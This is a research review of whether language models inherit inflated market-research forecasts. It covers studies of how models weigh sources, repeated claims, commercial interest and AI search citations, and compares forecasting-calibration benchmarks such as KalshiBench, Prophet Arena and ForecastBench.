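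### Whether the web could teach a discount for forecasts

For most publishers of market forecasts, few web pages compare old forecasts with what happened. To check a forecast, a model would have to match it with a count in another document and work out whether the two used the same definition.

The lack of a source label might be less of a problem for market-research press releases because they look very much alike, with a phrase such as "is expected to reach", a figure in billions and a compound growth rate. A model could learn to discount the whole genre, which would give it far more examples to learn from than any one firm's record. Developers could also label each page with its source, such as its web address. A model that discounts the genre would still miss copies in which a blogger restated the number in other words.

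Even then, the model would need to discount forecasts in a way that none of these experiments tested. In the tag experiment, a definition was either consistent with the answers or not, so the best response to the unreliable tag was to ignore the definition. If a publisher's forecasts run 2.5 times too high, the model should instead multiply them by 0.4, which requires it to learn a ratio.

An experimenter could test this by adapting the two-stage design. The first stage would contain forecasts from several invented publishers, along with separate documents reporting the outcomes. The median outcome would be 40% of the forecast for one publisher, while another publisher's forecasts would be accurate on average. The second stage would contain only new forecasts. If the model then estimated about 20 billion where the first publisher had forecast 50 billion, but about 50 billion where the second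 had forecast the same figure, it would have learned to discount the first publisher's forecasts. Adding a thousand reworded copies of the first publisher's forecast would show whether the model still discounted it after repetition.

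## How models weigh sources in text they are given to read

Judging a source should be much easier for a model during a web search than during training. In a search, it may read a press release with the publisher's name on the page and a rival estimate next to it. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) point out in *The SMeL Test* that pretraining text is unordered and unlabeled, and that a model rarely sees two documents on the same subject together. A model could therefore rank sources sensibly in a prompt and still have absorbed a vendor's figure in training regardless of who published it, much as Slocum and colleagues' models absorbed claims from documents they could identify as false.

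Weighing sources well in a prompt is therefore only weak evidence against the fourth premise, that models do not discount claims enough by source. It still matters, because commercial forecasts can also reach a model's answers through search.

### Which sources models prefer

Schuster and colleagues gave 13 open models pairs of tables about a fictional person, building or product. The tables differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and each came from a different invented source. The researchers isolated the effect of the source by measuring how much adding the source labels changed the probability of each answer.

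The models generally preferred government agencies to newspapers, and 11 of the 13 ranked both above individuals and social media users. All 13 favored newspapers with a higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", nine models gave it a probability below 13%, although they had little basis for choosing either table.

The names of real news outlets also affect which articles models choose. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which models saw three articles about each of 3,855 news events, from outlets on the left, in the center and on the right. Most of the models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names between articles noticeably changed the models' choices. Telling the models not to favor any outlet had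 little effect and sometimes strengthened the preference.

Some of these preferences varied sensibly by topic. When models chose between papers with equivalent content, they chose the one from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 96% of comparisons about health and 19% of those about computer vision. A good discount for unreliable sources would also need to vary by topic, because a firm can be reliable about phone sales but not about connected devices.

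Khan and colleagues did not find out where the preferences come from. They searched ten pretraining collections for documents that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards", but the counts did not explain the rankings. Fox News had a high count and a low rank, while CNN and the BBC had low counts and high ranks. This rules out only the simple explanation that models prefer outlets whose names appear more often with the phrase, because the counts do not separate pages that praise an outlet's standards from pages that accuse it of lacking them. Post-training probably plays some part, since two models built on the same Llama base but with different post-training had markedly different preferences.

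### What happens when a claim is repeated

Schuster and colleagues then repeated the social media claim in the prompt and left the government claim as it was. They tried three versions:

| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift in preference, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 34 |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 |
| One table that named both users | 6 |

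In the first two versions, all 13 models switched to preferring the social media claim. When one table named both users, the models still preferred the government's claim. The models evidently responded more to repeated text than to the number of people behind it, because one user's claim pasted twice had five times the effect of two users named together. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually did not restore the original ranking.

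The proposed remedy is finetuning. A frozen copy of the model answers from conflicting tables that each appear once, and a second copy learns to give the same answer when one table appears twice. A smaller part of the training keeps the second copy close to the original on prompts without repetition. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B this way on claims from newspapers and individuals, then tested it on government and social media sources with a prompt that told it to consider credibility.

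When a government claim competed with a repeated claim that had no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2%, from 45.9 points to 9.55. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government. When the repeated claim came from social media, the effect fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. These are large improvements, but they come from testing one small model on exact repeats, which a simple program could have deleted. Forecasts repeated on the web are often reworded.

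In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) compared exact and reworded repeats. They showed four models one or more news reports stating each of 80 false claims about invented people, then asked the models to judge the claims. The reports appeared to come from different outlets unless they were marked as copies. The table gives the share of false claims each model accepted as true.

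| Model | One report | Three copies | Ten copies | Three different wordings | Three copies, with a note that they share one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 44% | 34% | 74% |
| phi4 14B | 21% | 90% | 50% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 85% | 100% | 0% |

Copies greatly increased acceptance in the two smallest models, though ten copies had less effect than three. Identical copies did not significantly increase acceptance in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it accepted the claim every time it was given three different wordings, which take little effort to produce.

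Gemini 2.5 Pro also overreacted to the note. It accepted a single report 64% of the time, and three copies of that report should count for about as much. With the note, however, it accepted none of the false claims and none of the true claims about invented people. A model that reacted this way to market forecasts would ignore a vendor's figure once it learned that other sites had copied it, even if the vendor had a good record.

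Copying is common in real news. In a sample of 200,000 articles, Metales and colleagues linked 18.9% to a near-copy at another outlet, which is an undercount because many matching articles were not in the sample. Removing such copies before the models were given the text reduced the number of false claims that all four models accepted. But the near-copy detector missed all 600 articles that three language models had reworded. A second detector looked for reports that added few new names, dates or figures. It caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, but only 17% of the stories that journalists had written themselves from a shared source, such as a press release. Those stories usually include some new details, so they look like independent reporting. A story that adds a quotation to a vendor's forecast would probably get past both detectors.

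The newest models can weigh dependent evidence very well if the prompt describes it fully. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65% of the time, and the prompt stated how strongly errors from the same source were correlated, so the researchers could calculate exactly how much weight the reports deserved. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if the correlation is zero, 1.7 if it is 0.3, 1.3 if it is 0.6, and one if they are copies.

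The researchers then told the models to count only the earliest report from each source. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed this instruction almost perfectly, which made their answers worse when the reports erred independently. The decline was almost exactly what the rule itself would cause, which implies that their answers without the instruction had been close to the correct probabilities. The instruction made Claude Haiku 5.5's answers worse when the reports were independent and better when they were copies.

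Counting each source once works well for reprinted press releases but poorly for analysts who share some data and do their own calculations. Web pages rarely show whether a forecast was reprinted or calculated separately, let alone how closely it correlates with other forecasts.

### Recognizing a weak source and using it anyway

Ahdritz and Kleiman tested whether models could ignore documents that deserved no trust. They generated documents about fictional government agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of seven sources, from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and anonymous conspiracy theories. Every document carried a web address or other source label, and the prompt warned the models to discard untrustworthy sources. In three tasks, the models had to decline to answer a question when only an untrustworthy source covered it, choose between a reliable and an unreliable source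 that disagreed, and write a summary without using the unreliable source.

| Model | Error rate with only a worthless source | Error rate when two sources disagreed | Summaries that used the unreliable source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99–100% | 10–34% | 20–79% |
| o4-mini | 96–100% | 1–7% | 24–79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37–71% | 3–29% | 5–67% |

The ranges cover different sources, and Reddit was usually the hardest for models to resist. Models that reason before answering did better overall, particularly when two sources disagreed. But o4-mini almost never declined to answer when it had only a bad source, even though it almost always chose the better of two. This matters for obscure markets, where a search may return only one vendor's press release.

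The models could identify the better sources when asked, but their output did not always reflect this. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning included the statement that fan fiction is not a factual source. It then drafted a vague sentence based on the story, and its final summary named the story's invented grant program. These error rates may not carry over to forecasts, because press releases are much more trustworthy than fan fiction and the models tested are older than current ones.

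Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) measured the same gap with numbers in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*. They asked 13 models, including GPT-5, for figures such as a country's ratio of teachers to pupils in a given year. They then told each model that a real news site gave a different figure, often two or three times too high or too low, and recorded how far the model moved from its first answer.

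A site's reliability made almost no difference to how far models moved their answers. The rank correlation was 0.03, where 1 would mean that models always moved further for more reliable sites. The correlation with the site's popularity was only 0.07. Larger and newer models were better at telling whether a claim would make their answers more accurate, but no better at using the source.

How much the models updated depended little on a site's actual reliability, partly because they misjudged the sites and partly because they did not make full use of their own ratings. When the researchers asked them to rate each site's reliability before updating, their ratings had a correlation of 0.41 with a score that combined several published ratings, and 0.46 with how much they updated. Asking for a rating first raised the correlation between actual reliability and the size of the update, but only to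 0.089.

These results may differ from the clear ranking that Schuster and colleagues found because the two studies made different comparisons. Schuster and colleagues compared government agencies with social media users, on questions the models had no prior information about, while Ashkinaze and colleagues compared news sites with each other, on questions the models had already answered. Models may respond much more to the kind of source than to differences in quality within a kind. If so, they would have trouble weighing market forecasts, because a vendor, a market-research firm and a university economist all look like respectable sources.

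### Commercial interest and past accuracy

A source's name, popularity, style and type of institution are poor guides to a forecast's accuracy. It would be more useful to know whether the publisher gains from the forecast and how its earlier forecasts turned out. Fewer experiments have varied these two factors.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested commercial interest directly. Their standard of comparison was a formula from psychology in which a speaker chooses what to say by its effect on a joint reward,

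$$R_{\text{joint}} = \lambda R_L + (1-\lambda) R_S,$$

where $R_L$ is the listener's reward, $R_S$ is the speaker's, and $\lambda$ measures the speaker's benevolence from 0 to 1. A rational listener works backward from this. If a stranger with a low $\lambda$ earns $1,000 for recommending an investment, the recommendation is weak evidence that the investment is good, because the stranger would probably have recommended a bad one too.

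In short scenarios about finance, property and medicine, the researchers varied the speaker's payment and closeness to the listener. The judgments of models without built-in reasoning correlated with the formula's predictions at above 0.78. Reasoning models did worse, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.72. When the researchers gave models 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, for products such as nutrition powders, the correlation fell below 0.2. A prompt that drew attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives raised the correlation substantially.

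A press release is much more like the YouTube segments than the short scenarios, because it never states that the firm profits from optimistic forecasts. A reader has to infer that interest from a link to buy the full report. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that a model may discount a vendor's forecast when a user points out the vendor's interest, but not when the model has to notice the interest itself.

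*Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites work by Zhou and colleagues in which models learned how much to trust other agents from a history of their interactions. But models can also misuse a source's stated accuracy. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Gemma and Qwen models answered four-option questions after seeing an answer suggested by a predictor with a stated accuracy. Both models moved substantially toward the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 25%, which is no better than guessing, or 0%, which means the suggested answer is wrong. They also moved further toward the suggested answer when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%.

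The prompts in *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) have the most relevant wording, stating that a source was accurate on 95% or 55% of its past forecasting tasks. But the source has no name or financial interest, and it predicts only which of two outcomes will come next in a series. No experiment appears to give a model both a named publisher's record on market forecasts and that publisher's commercial interest before asking for the model's own estimate.

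How much a model should rely on a source also depends on what the model already knows. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that equally reliable sources can raise a model's accuracy where the model is weak and lower it where the model is strong. So a vendor's forecast might improve an answer about connected pet feeders but worsen one about the whole AI market.

### Commercial pages in AI search

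Researchers disagree about how many of the pages cited by AI search tools are commercial, mainly because they asked different questions. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, a study of brand visibility, found that 75.2% of citations went to pages owned by businesses other than the brand in question, such as competitors and vendors in the same category.

*Navigating the Shift* (2026) found that when users wanted to buy something, 52% to 68% of the citations in AI answers were to company sites. When users were comparing options, 59% to 86% were to independent media and review sites. In *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025), which also asked about brands, independent sites made up 87.3% of Claude's sources and 93.5% of ChatGPT's. News media made up 28.8% of the sources cited by Chinese-language tools, and company sites made up 12.9%, according to *What Do Chinese-Language Generative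 Search Engines Cite and Surface?* (2026).

The results also depend on how citations are counted. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that government sites received 33.0% of citations to the 25 most-cited websites, and Wikipedia 15.2%. A top-25 list will mostly miss company pages because citations to them are spread across many sites. In the Chinese-language audit, the 20,510 citations to company sites went to 6,589 domains.

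None of these audits focused on market forecasts. A question about the size of a market in 2030 is informational, which might favor independent sites, but market-research firms publish pages whose titles match such questions almost word for word. Even an answer that cites no company pages could come entirely from a commercial forecast, because most of these classifications would count a news article that repeats a vendor's figure as independent.

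Some companies now write pages for AI tools to cite, a practice called generative engine optimization. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* found that the most-cited type of article was the listicle, such as a ranking of the best products, and that tools reuse one such page across many prompts. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) found that most of the variation in citations arises in retrieval, before the model writes its answer. If retrieval returns five pages that all repeat the same vendor's number, even a model that judges sources very well can do little except express doubt or search again.

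Citations also don't fully show where an answer came from. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026) warns that a system can retrieve pages it does not cite, write from what it learned in training, or attach citations after choosing its answer. A vendor's figure with a government link beside it may therefore have come from training or from a page the system retrieved but did not cite.

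### Predicting success from promotional text

Models can nonetheless make useful predictions from text written to sell. For *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) chose 30 technology projects raising money on Kickstarter, all launched after the models' training cutoffs. GPT-5 summarized each campaign page in about 500 words, covering the product, team, main features and risks. The summaries left out the product's name, the money raised so far and public comments.

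Each model read every pair of summaries in both orders and predicted which project would raise more. The researchers registered the predictions before the campaigns ended. They also tested 346 managers, who judged pairs as the models did, and three MBA-trained investors, who ranked all 30 projects without using any technology.

| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
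|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79% |
| Best of the three investors | 0.45 | 67% |
| 346 managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |

The lead over the managers is clear, but the lead over the best investor is less certain because there were only 30 projects (p = 0.063). Models varied widely, and the Claude models came near the bottom.

This is good evidence that a model can tell strong pitches from weak ones, but it doesn't show that the model can correct for exaggeration. The models only ranked the projects, so a model that predicted every project would raise three times what it did would still have had a correlation of 0.74. Csaszar and colleagues also measured how much money the public gave, which depends partly on how persuasive the pitch was. A model could therefore have scored well by ranking highest the pitches that backers found most convincing. With a market forecast,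 being persuaded by the same text as everyone else is the error to avoid. The summaries also put every pitch into the same format, which removed much of the promotional style found on the web.

### A worked example

Suppose a user asks how many connected devices there will be in ten years, and the prompt contains five search results. One is a vendor's forecast of 50 billion, three are articles that copy the vendor's figure, and one is an independent analyst's estimate of 25 billion.

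Nobody appears to have tested this exact prompt, but the experiments suggest some likely results. The open models that Schuster and colleagues tested would probably choose 50 billion, particularly if the copies were word for word. A model like Gemini 2.5 Pro might discount identical copies but accept reworded ones as confirmation. If a note revealed the copying, the model might overcorrect and ignore the vendor. The newest models could probably weigh the five results correctly if the prompt gave each source's past accuracy and stated which articles were copies, but ordinary search results don't provide that information.

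A sound reader would first treat the four matching figures as one forecast, unless an article showed signs of checking it. The next step is to apply a source discount. Suppose the vendor has the invented record used earlier, with outcomes at a median of 40% of its forecasts, so that its 50 billion becomes 20 billion. Suppose also that the analyst's past estimates have been right on average, with errors half as widely spread as the vendor's when both are measured as logarithms. If the two forecasters' errors are independent, each estimate should get a weight of one over the square of its spread, so the analyst gets four times the vendor's weight:

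$$\exp\left(\frac{1 \times \ln 20 + 4 \times \ln 25}{5}\right) \approx 24 \text{ billion}.$$

Other ways of reading the same five results give very different answers:

| Treatment of the five results | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Take the most common figure | 50 billion |
| Average all five figures | 45 billion |
| Count the vendor once, with no discount, and average | 37.5 billion |
| Count the vendor once, discount it and weight by past accuracy | 24 billion |

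Removing the copies closes less than half of the gap between 50 and 24 billion, and closing the rest requires knowing the vendor's record. Once the discount is applied, counting all four copies mostly makes the reader overconfident. The estimate changes only slightly, to about 22 billion, but the range is about a fifth too narrow because the reader treats the copies as four independent forecasts.

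## How well calibrated models are on forecasting questions

Commercial forecasts usually sound certain. If models picked up that certainty along with the numbers, they should be overconfident when they forecast real events. Researchers have tested models on thousands of events, and the results range from severe overconfidence to better calibration than a prediction market. Much of that range comes from differences in test design.

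### What makes a forecasting test fair

*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) shows how a model can appear to predict an outcome that it is recalling. Its example is a headline from 28 July 2020, which reported that Kodak's shares had tripled after a loan to make drug ingredients. A model asked whether this was good news for the share price could reason about the loan, but it could also recall the next day's reports that the shares had risen fast enough to trigger 20 trading halts.

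To separate reasoning from memory, researchers estimated how familiar each headline was to Llama 3.3. They averaged the probabilities the model gave to the least likely 20% of a headline's tokens, since text a model has never seen tends to contain more unlikely tokens. The model's forecasts worked better on familiar headlines, which should not happen if they were based only on reasoning. An increase of one standard deviation in the model's prediction went with a next-day return 0.197 percentage points higher, and an increase of one standard deviation in familiarity added 0.077 points to that effect. When the researchers tested Llama 2 on news from after its release, familiarity no longer made a significant difference.

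A model's memory can also be partly right. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 100 events from before their knowledge cutoffs. Gemini 2.5 Flash remembered which song had reached number one in July 2023, but matched it to a chart with a slightly different date. A model could also remember a count of connected devices but attach it to the wrong year.

A fair test uses questions that resolve after the model's training cutoff. If the model can search, the test should also run before the answer is known, because a search about a past event can return pages written afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists several papers in which models appeared to beat superforecasters on questions that had already resolved. It treats none of them as conclusive, partly because many of the researchers acknowledged leaks. Epoch AI explains that ForecastBench, a benchmark run by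 the Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this problem by asking only about events whose outcomes are still unknown.

A model's scores also need a baseline for comparison. The easiest one to beat is forecasting the base rate for every question. If 40% of the questions resolve "yes", forecasting 40% every time earns a Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) of 0.24. Prediction markets and skilled human forecasters are harder to beat, but a model that can see their forecasts may do well just by copying them.

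### KalshiBench and its confidence scale

Nel (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, introduced KalshiBench, which draws on Kalshi, a US exchange where people bet on real events. Five models answered 300 yes-or-no questions that resolved in October and November 2025. They saw each question and its resolution rules but could not search. (Nel lists the cutoffs of GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 only as "October 2025", so those two may have seen a few early outcomes.)

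| Model | Correct answers | Calibration error | Wrong when over 90% sure | "No" answers | Stated confidences below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 69.3% | 0.120 | 20.8% | 191 | 177 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.3% | 0.284 | 14.7% | 204 | 42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.7% | 0.297 | 32.4% | 228 | 117 |
| Kimi-K2 | 67.1% | 0.298 | 31.1% | 211 | 70 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.3% | 0.395 | 27.7% | 231 | 1 |

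Nel concludes that all five models were overconfident and that extended reasoning made calibration worse, since GPT-5.2 produced the longest reasoning and had the largest calibration error. But judging by the last two columns, much of that error may have a simpler explanation.

Each model was prompted to answer "yes" or "no" and then give its confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that answered "no" should have given a number below 50. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave a number below 50 only once, so it was probably stating its confidence in its own answer. If it answered "no" with 95% confidence and was right, the scoring treated this as a 95% forecast of "yes" that turned out wrong. DeepSeek and Kimi seem to have made the same mistake often, Qwen about half the time, and Claude rarely.

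Nel reports that when GPT-5.2 was at least 90% sure, it was right only 33.7% of the time, but also that it was wrong only 27.7% of the time. The 33.7% appears to be the share of those questions that resolved "yes", regardless of what GPT-5.2 answered, which would explain the contradiction.

Comparing each model's confidence in its own answers with its accuracy avoids the problem. GPT-5.2's confidence averaged 80.1%, about 15 points above its accuracy. The gap was 16 points for Qwen, 12 for Kimi, 9 for DeepSeek and 4.5 for Claude. All five models were still overconfident, but by much less than the headline calibration errors suggest, and GPT-5.2 no longer stands out.

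The error rates at high confidence are more trustworthy because they come from counting wrong answers directly. When models were more than 90% sure, they were right between 68% and 85% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model to beat the base rate, with a Brier score of 0.227 against 0.24, although the confusion over the scale probably worsened the other four scores.

### Prophet Arena

Yang and colleagues also took their questions from Kalshi, but the results on their benchmark, Prophet Arena, were much more favorable. The benchmark covered 1,367 events that resolved before 11 October 2025 and included 72,136 yes-or-no markets. An event can have many markets, such as one for each team that might win a championship.

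A search agent collected news about each event, and every model received the same news along with recent market prices. The researchers dropped forecasts made within three hours of an event's resolution, when access to the latest news matters more than judgment. They tested 23 models and highlighted five:

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 | 0.042 |
| Market prices | 0.187 | 0.069 |
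| Grok 4 | 0.189 | 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 | 0.041 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.197 | 0.067 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | 0.060 |

GPT-5's lead over the market in Brier score was within the margin of error, but all five models had a lower calibration error than the market. This did not make them profitable. Betting a dollar on each market according to GPT-5's forecasts would have returned 94 cents on average.

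The models were also more cautious than the market. For outcomes that occurred, most models usually gave a lower probability than the market price. That comparison alone can't show that they were too cautious, because a higher probability always looks better once an event has happened. Their lower calibration errors suggest that it was reasonable to give less extreme probabilities than the market did.

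### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The models in Prophet Arena had much more information than those in KalshiBench, which had neither news nor market prices. For 100 of the Prophet Arena events, Yang and colleagues compared forecasts made with both, with only one, and with neither. Forecasts were best with both, only slightly worse with prices alone, and worst with neither. A model that copied the market prices would have had a calibration error of 0.069, lower than that of any model in KalshiBench.

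The numbers of forecasts also differed. KalshiBench's 300 questions leave about 30 in each of the ten bins used to calculate calibration error, so chance alone creates gaps between stated probabilities and outcomes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the same probabilities as Claude Opus 4.5 would still average an error of about 0.06. Claude's true error was therefore probably somewhat below the measured 0.12. Chance has much less effect on errors calculated from tens of thousands of markets.

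Prophet Arena's calibration error also pools all markets, so events with many contenders count for more. If 30 teams can win a championship, 29 must lose, and it is easy to be well calibrated about long shots. The Brier score gives every event equal weight, which may be why the models look less impressive on it.

Finally, sports made up 76% of the events in Prophet Arena but 28% of the questions in KalshiBench. The two studies also tested different models, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributed.

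KalshiBench is more relevant to the inheritance claim than Prophet Arena, because the models it tested had little to rely on except their training. Prophet Arena is closer to how people use an assistant with search. A model that absorbed exaggerated figures in training could still do well on Prophet Arena by following the market.

### Forecasts from the question alone

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) also tested models without search or prices, on 3,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On about 1,500 questions that resolved on or after 30 June 2025, four Claude models had Brier scores of 0.183 to 0.192, compared with 0.216 for the base rate. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.210, which was statistically indistinguishable from the base rate, and the smaller Qwen2.5 7B scored 0.234, which was worse. Newer and more expensive Claude models did not forecast significantly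 better.

They split the Brier score into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability} - \text{resolution} + \text{uncertainty}.$$

Reliability is the mean squared gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened, so lower is better. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones, and higher is better. Uncertainty is the score of a forecaster who always gives the base rate. For Claude Opus, the values were

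$$0.012 - 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193.$$

Perfect calibration would have improved Claude Opus's Brier score only from 0.193 to 0.181. The square root of that 0.012 difference is about 0.11, so its stated probabilities were typically about 11 percentage points away from the observed frequencies, similar to Claude's calibration error in KalshiBench. Its larger weakness was in distinguishing events that happened from those that didn't, which is unsurprising for a model with no recent news.

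The split also showed an effect of memory that was not visible in the Brier scores. Resolution was higher, at 0.048, on questions that resolved before 2025, whose outcomes could have been in the training data. But the overall Brier score on those questions was worse, at 0.207, because the outcomes were more evenly divided and the probabilities were less well calibrated.

The date that separated the two groups was too early for at least one model. Li and colleagues list Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff as January 2026, and only 664 of its 1,152 "post-cutoff" questions resolved after that. Claude Opus 4.1 is a cleaner test because its cutoff was in March 2025, and it had the best score, 0.183. Leaked outcomes therefore can't explain why the Claude models beat the base rate.

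The Claude models also tended to err on the same questions. Their squared errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.53 on the older questions and 0.75 on the newer ones. Li and colleagues attribute this to a shared tendency to hedge toward the base rate. Similar training text could also produce shared errors, but so could similar post-training or questions that surprised everyone.

### How models compare with skilled forecasters

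In 2024, skilled human forecasters were clearly ahead of language models. *A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) introduced ForecastBench and found that models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did only about as well as a simple median of human forecasts. By October 2025, *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) described the superforecasters' remaining lead as modest.

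In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms.

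Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the superforecasters had last made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems kept improving. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the outcome. But the Forecasting Research Institute lists the same limitation and planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

ForecastBench also gives forecasters a market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) measures the effect of that price using an index equal to 100 × (1 − √Brier), adjusted for question difficulty. Always answering 50% scores about 50 on this index.

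| Forecaster | Index on market questions, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, given the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters, who also saw the price | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The baseline models would have scored higher by copying the market price than they did with their own forecasts. Of the 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market, and none was clearly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests.

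The forecasting platform Metaculus hides its professionals' forecasts from competing bots, so its scores are better evidence that AI systems have caught up, although a bot can still find other people's forecasts online. A team of the ten best bots trailed ten professionals by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 points in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the gap had shrunk to 0.26 points, far too small to be statistically significant. Four professionals still outscored every individual bot.

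These systems are mostly built for forecasting, with their own search tools and several models. In November 2026, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) put general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind them. The results make it hard to argue that models are hopelessly overconfident about the future in general. But they measure accuracy when the systems have good information, so they don't show whether a model's unaided estimate of a market in 2030 is accurate.

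### Technology questions and numeric ranges

Few of the questions in these benchmarks resemble a commercial forecast. KalshiBench has 30 questions about companies and one about science and technology, which Claude Opus 4.5 got wrong. In Prophet Arena, subjects other than sports, entertainment and politics together make up 9% of the events. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from databases covering subjects such as armed conflict, economic statistics and share prices. None of these studies reports how many questions concern market size or adoption.

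Li and colleagues have the largest reported sample of technology questions, with 95 on science and technology in the newer group. The table gives Brier scores for subjects with at least 30 questions, except a large "other" category.

| Subject | Questions | Four Claude models | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 243 | 0.195–0.208 | 0.229 |
| Crypto | 178 | 0.164–0.176 | 0.203 |
| Weather | 115 | 0.123–0.166 | 0.210 |
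| Science and technology | 95 | 0.159–0.190 | 0.274 |
| Politics | 64 | 0.165–0.219 | 0.220 |
| Geopolitics | 34 | 0.102–0.229 | 0.149 |

Three of the four Claude models did slightly better on science and technology questions than they did overall, and the fourth did about the same. Qwen 7B did worse on these questions than on any other subject, and would have scored better on them by answering 50% every time. Comparisons between subjects are rough because it is easier to score well on a subject with many unlikely events.

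Almost all of these questions are yes-or-no or have several outcomes to choose from. The exception is Metaculus, whose spring 2026 tournament also included questions answered with a probability distribution over numbers, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. On the 21 numeric questions that both teams answered, the bots beat the professionals by 3.47 points, after losing by 23.2 points on such questions a year earlier. The sample is small, and the scores do not show whether the bots' estimates were too high or too low. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in fall 2026, in which forecasters give, for example, the value that a quantity has a 90% chance of staying below.

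The forecasts also cover short periods. KalshiBench's questions all resolved within 46 days of one another, and those in the Metaculus tournament resolved by May 2026. Ericsson, by contrast, forecast the number of connected devices ten years ahead. A model that is well calibrated about Tesla's deliveries next quarter, when it can look up last quarter's, may not be well calibrated about the number of electric cars in 2035.

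### Where stated confidence comes from

A model learns to write statements like "I am 90% sure" from people, who use the language of uncertainty loosely. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson et al., 2025) cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. Percentages are less exact than they look, because people often round them to multiples of five and choose them partly for effect. A speaker may sound certain to persuade, or hedge to be polite.

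Ulmer and colleagues compared expressions of uncertainty in several collections of text with those produced by five commercial models. How often these expressions appeared in the collections depended heavily on the kind of text. The models' use of them also varied with the subject and the conversation, and the models' calibration errors reached 44%. In some models, words that strengthen or weaken a claim matched the correctness of the answers perfectly, while other models used more confident wording when their answers were wrong.

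This suggests that commercial text could affect a model's confidence without affecting its central estimates. Market-research press releases rarely contain hedges such as "perhaps". If a question about a market's size leads a model to write like a press release, the model may leave out hedges it would include in another setting. Nobody appears to have tested this. An experimenter could ask a model for the same forecast in the style of a press release, an academic paper and a casual conversation, and compare the stated ranges as well as the central estimates.

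Post-training is the better-documented cause. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues traced overconfident wording to it in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024). They found that the people whose ratings guide this training disliked expressions of uncertainty, so models trained to please them learn to sound sure. Nel suggests the same explanation for the KalshiBench results, though that experiment did not test it. This explanation would also fit the earlier finding that post-trained models make many more confident errors than their base models.

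Instructions can also influence stated confidence, but not reliably. Models tested on KalshiBench were overconfident even though the prompt included an instruction to be calibrated and an explanation of what that meant. Metaculus reminded its own bots in their prompt that the world usually changes slowly and that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. That advice might reduce exaggerated forecasts of growth, so the forecasts of a bot that follows it may not show a bias in the underlying model.

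### What calibration scores can reveal about inherited forecasts

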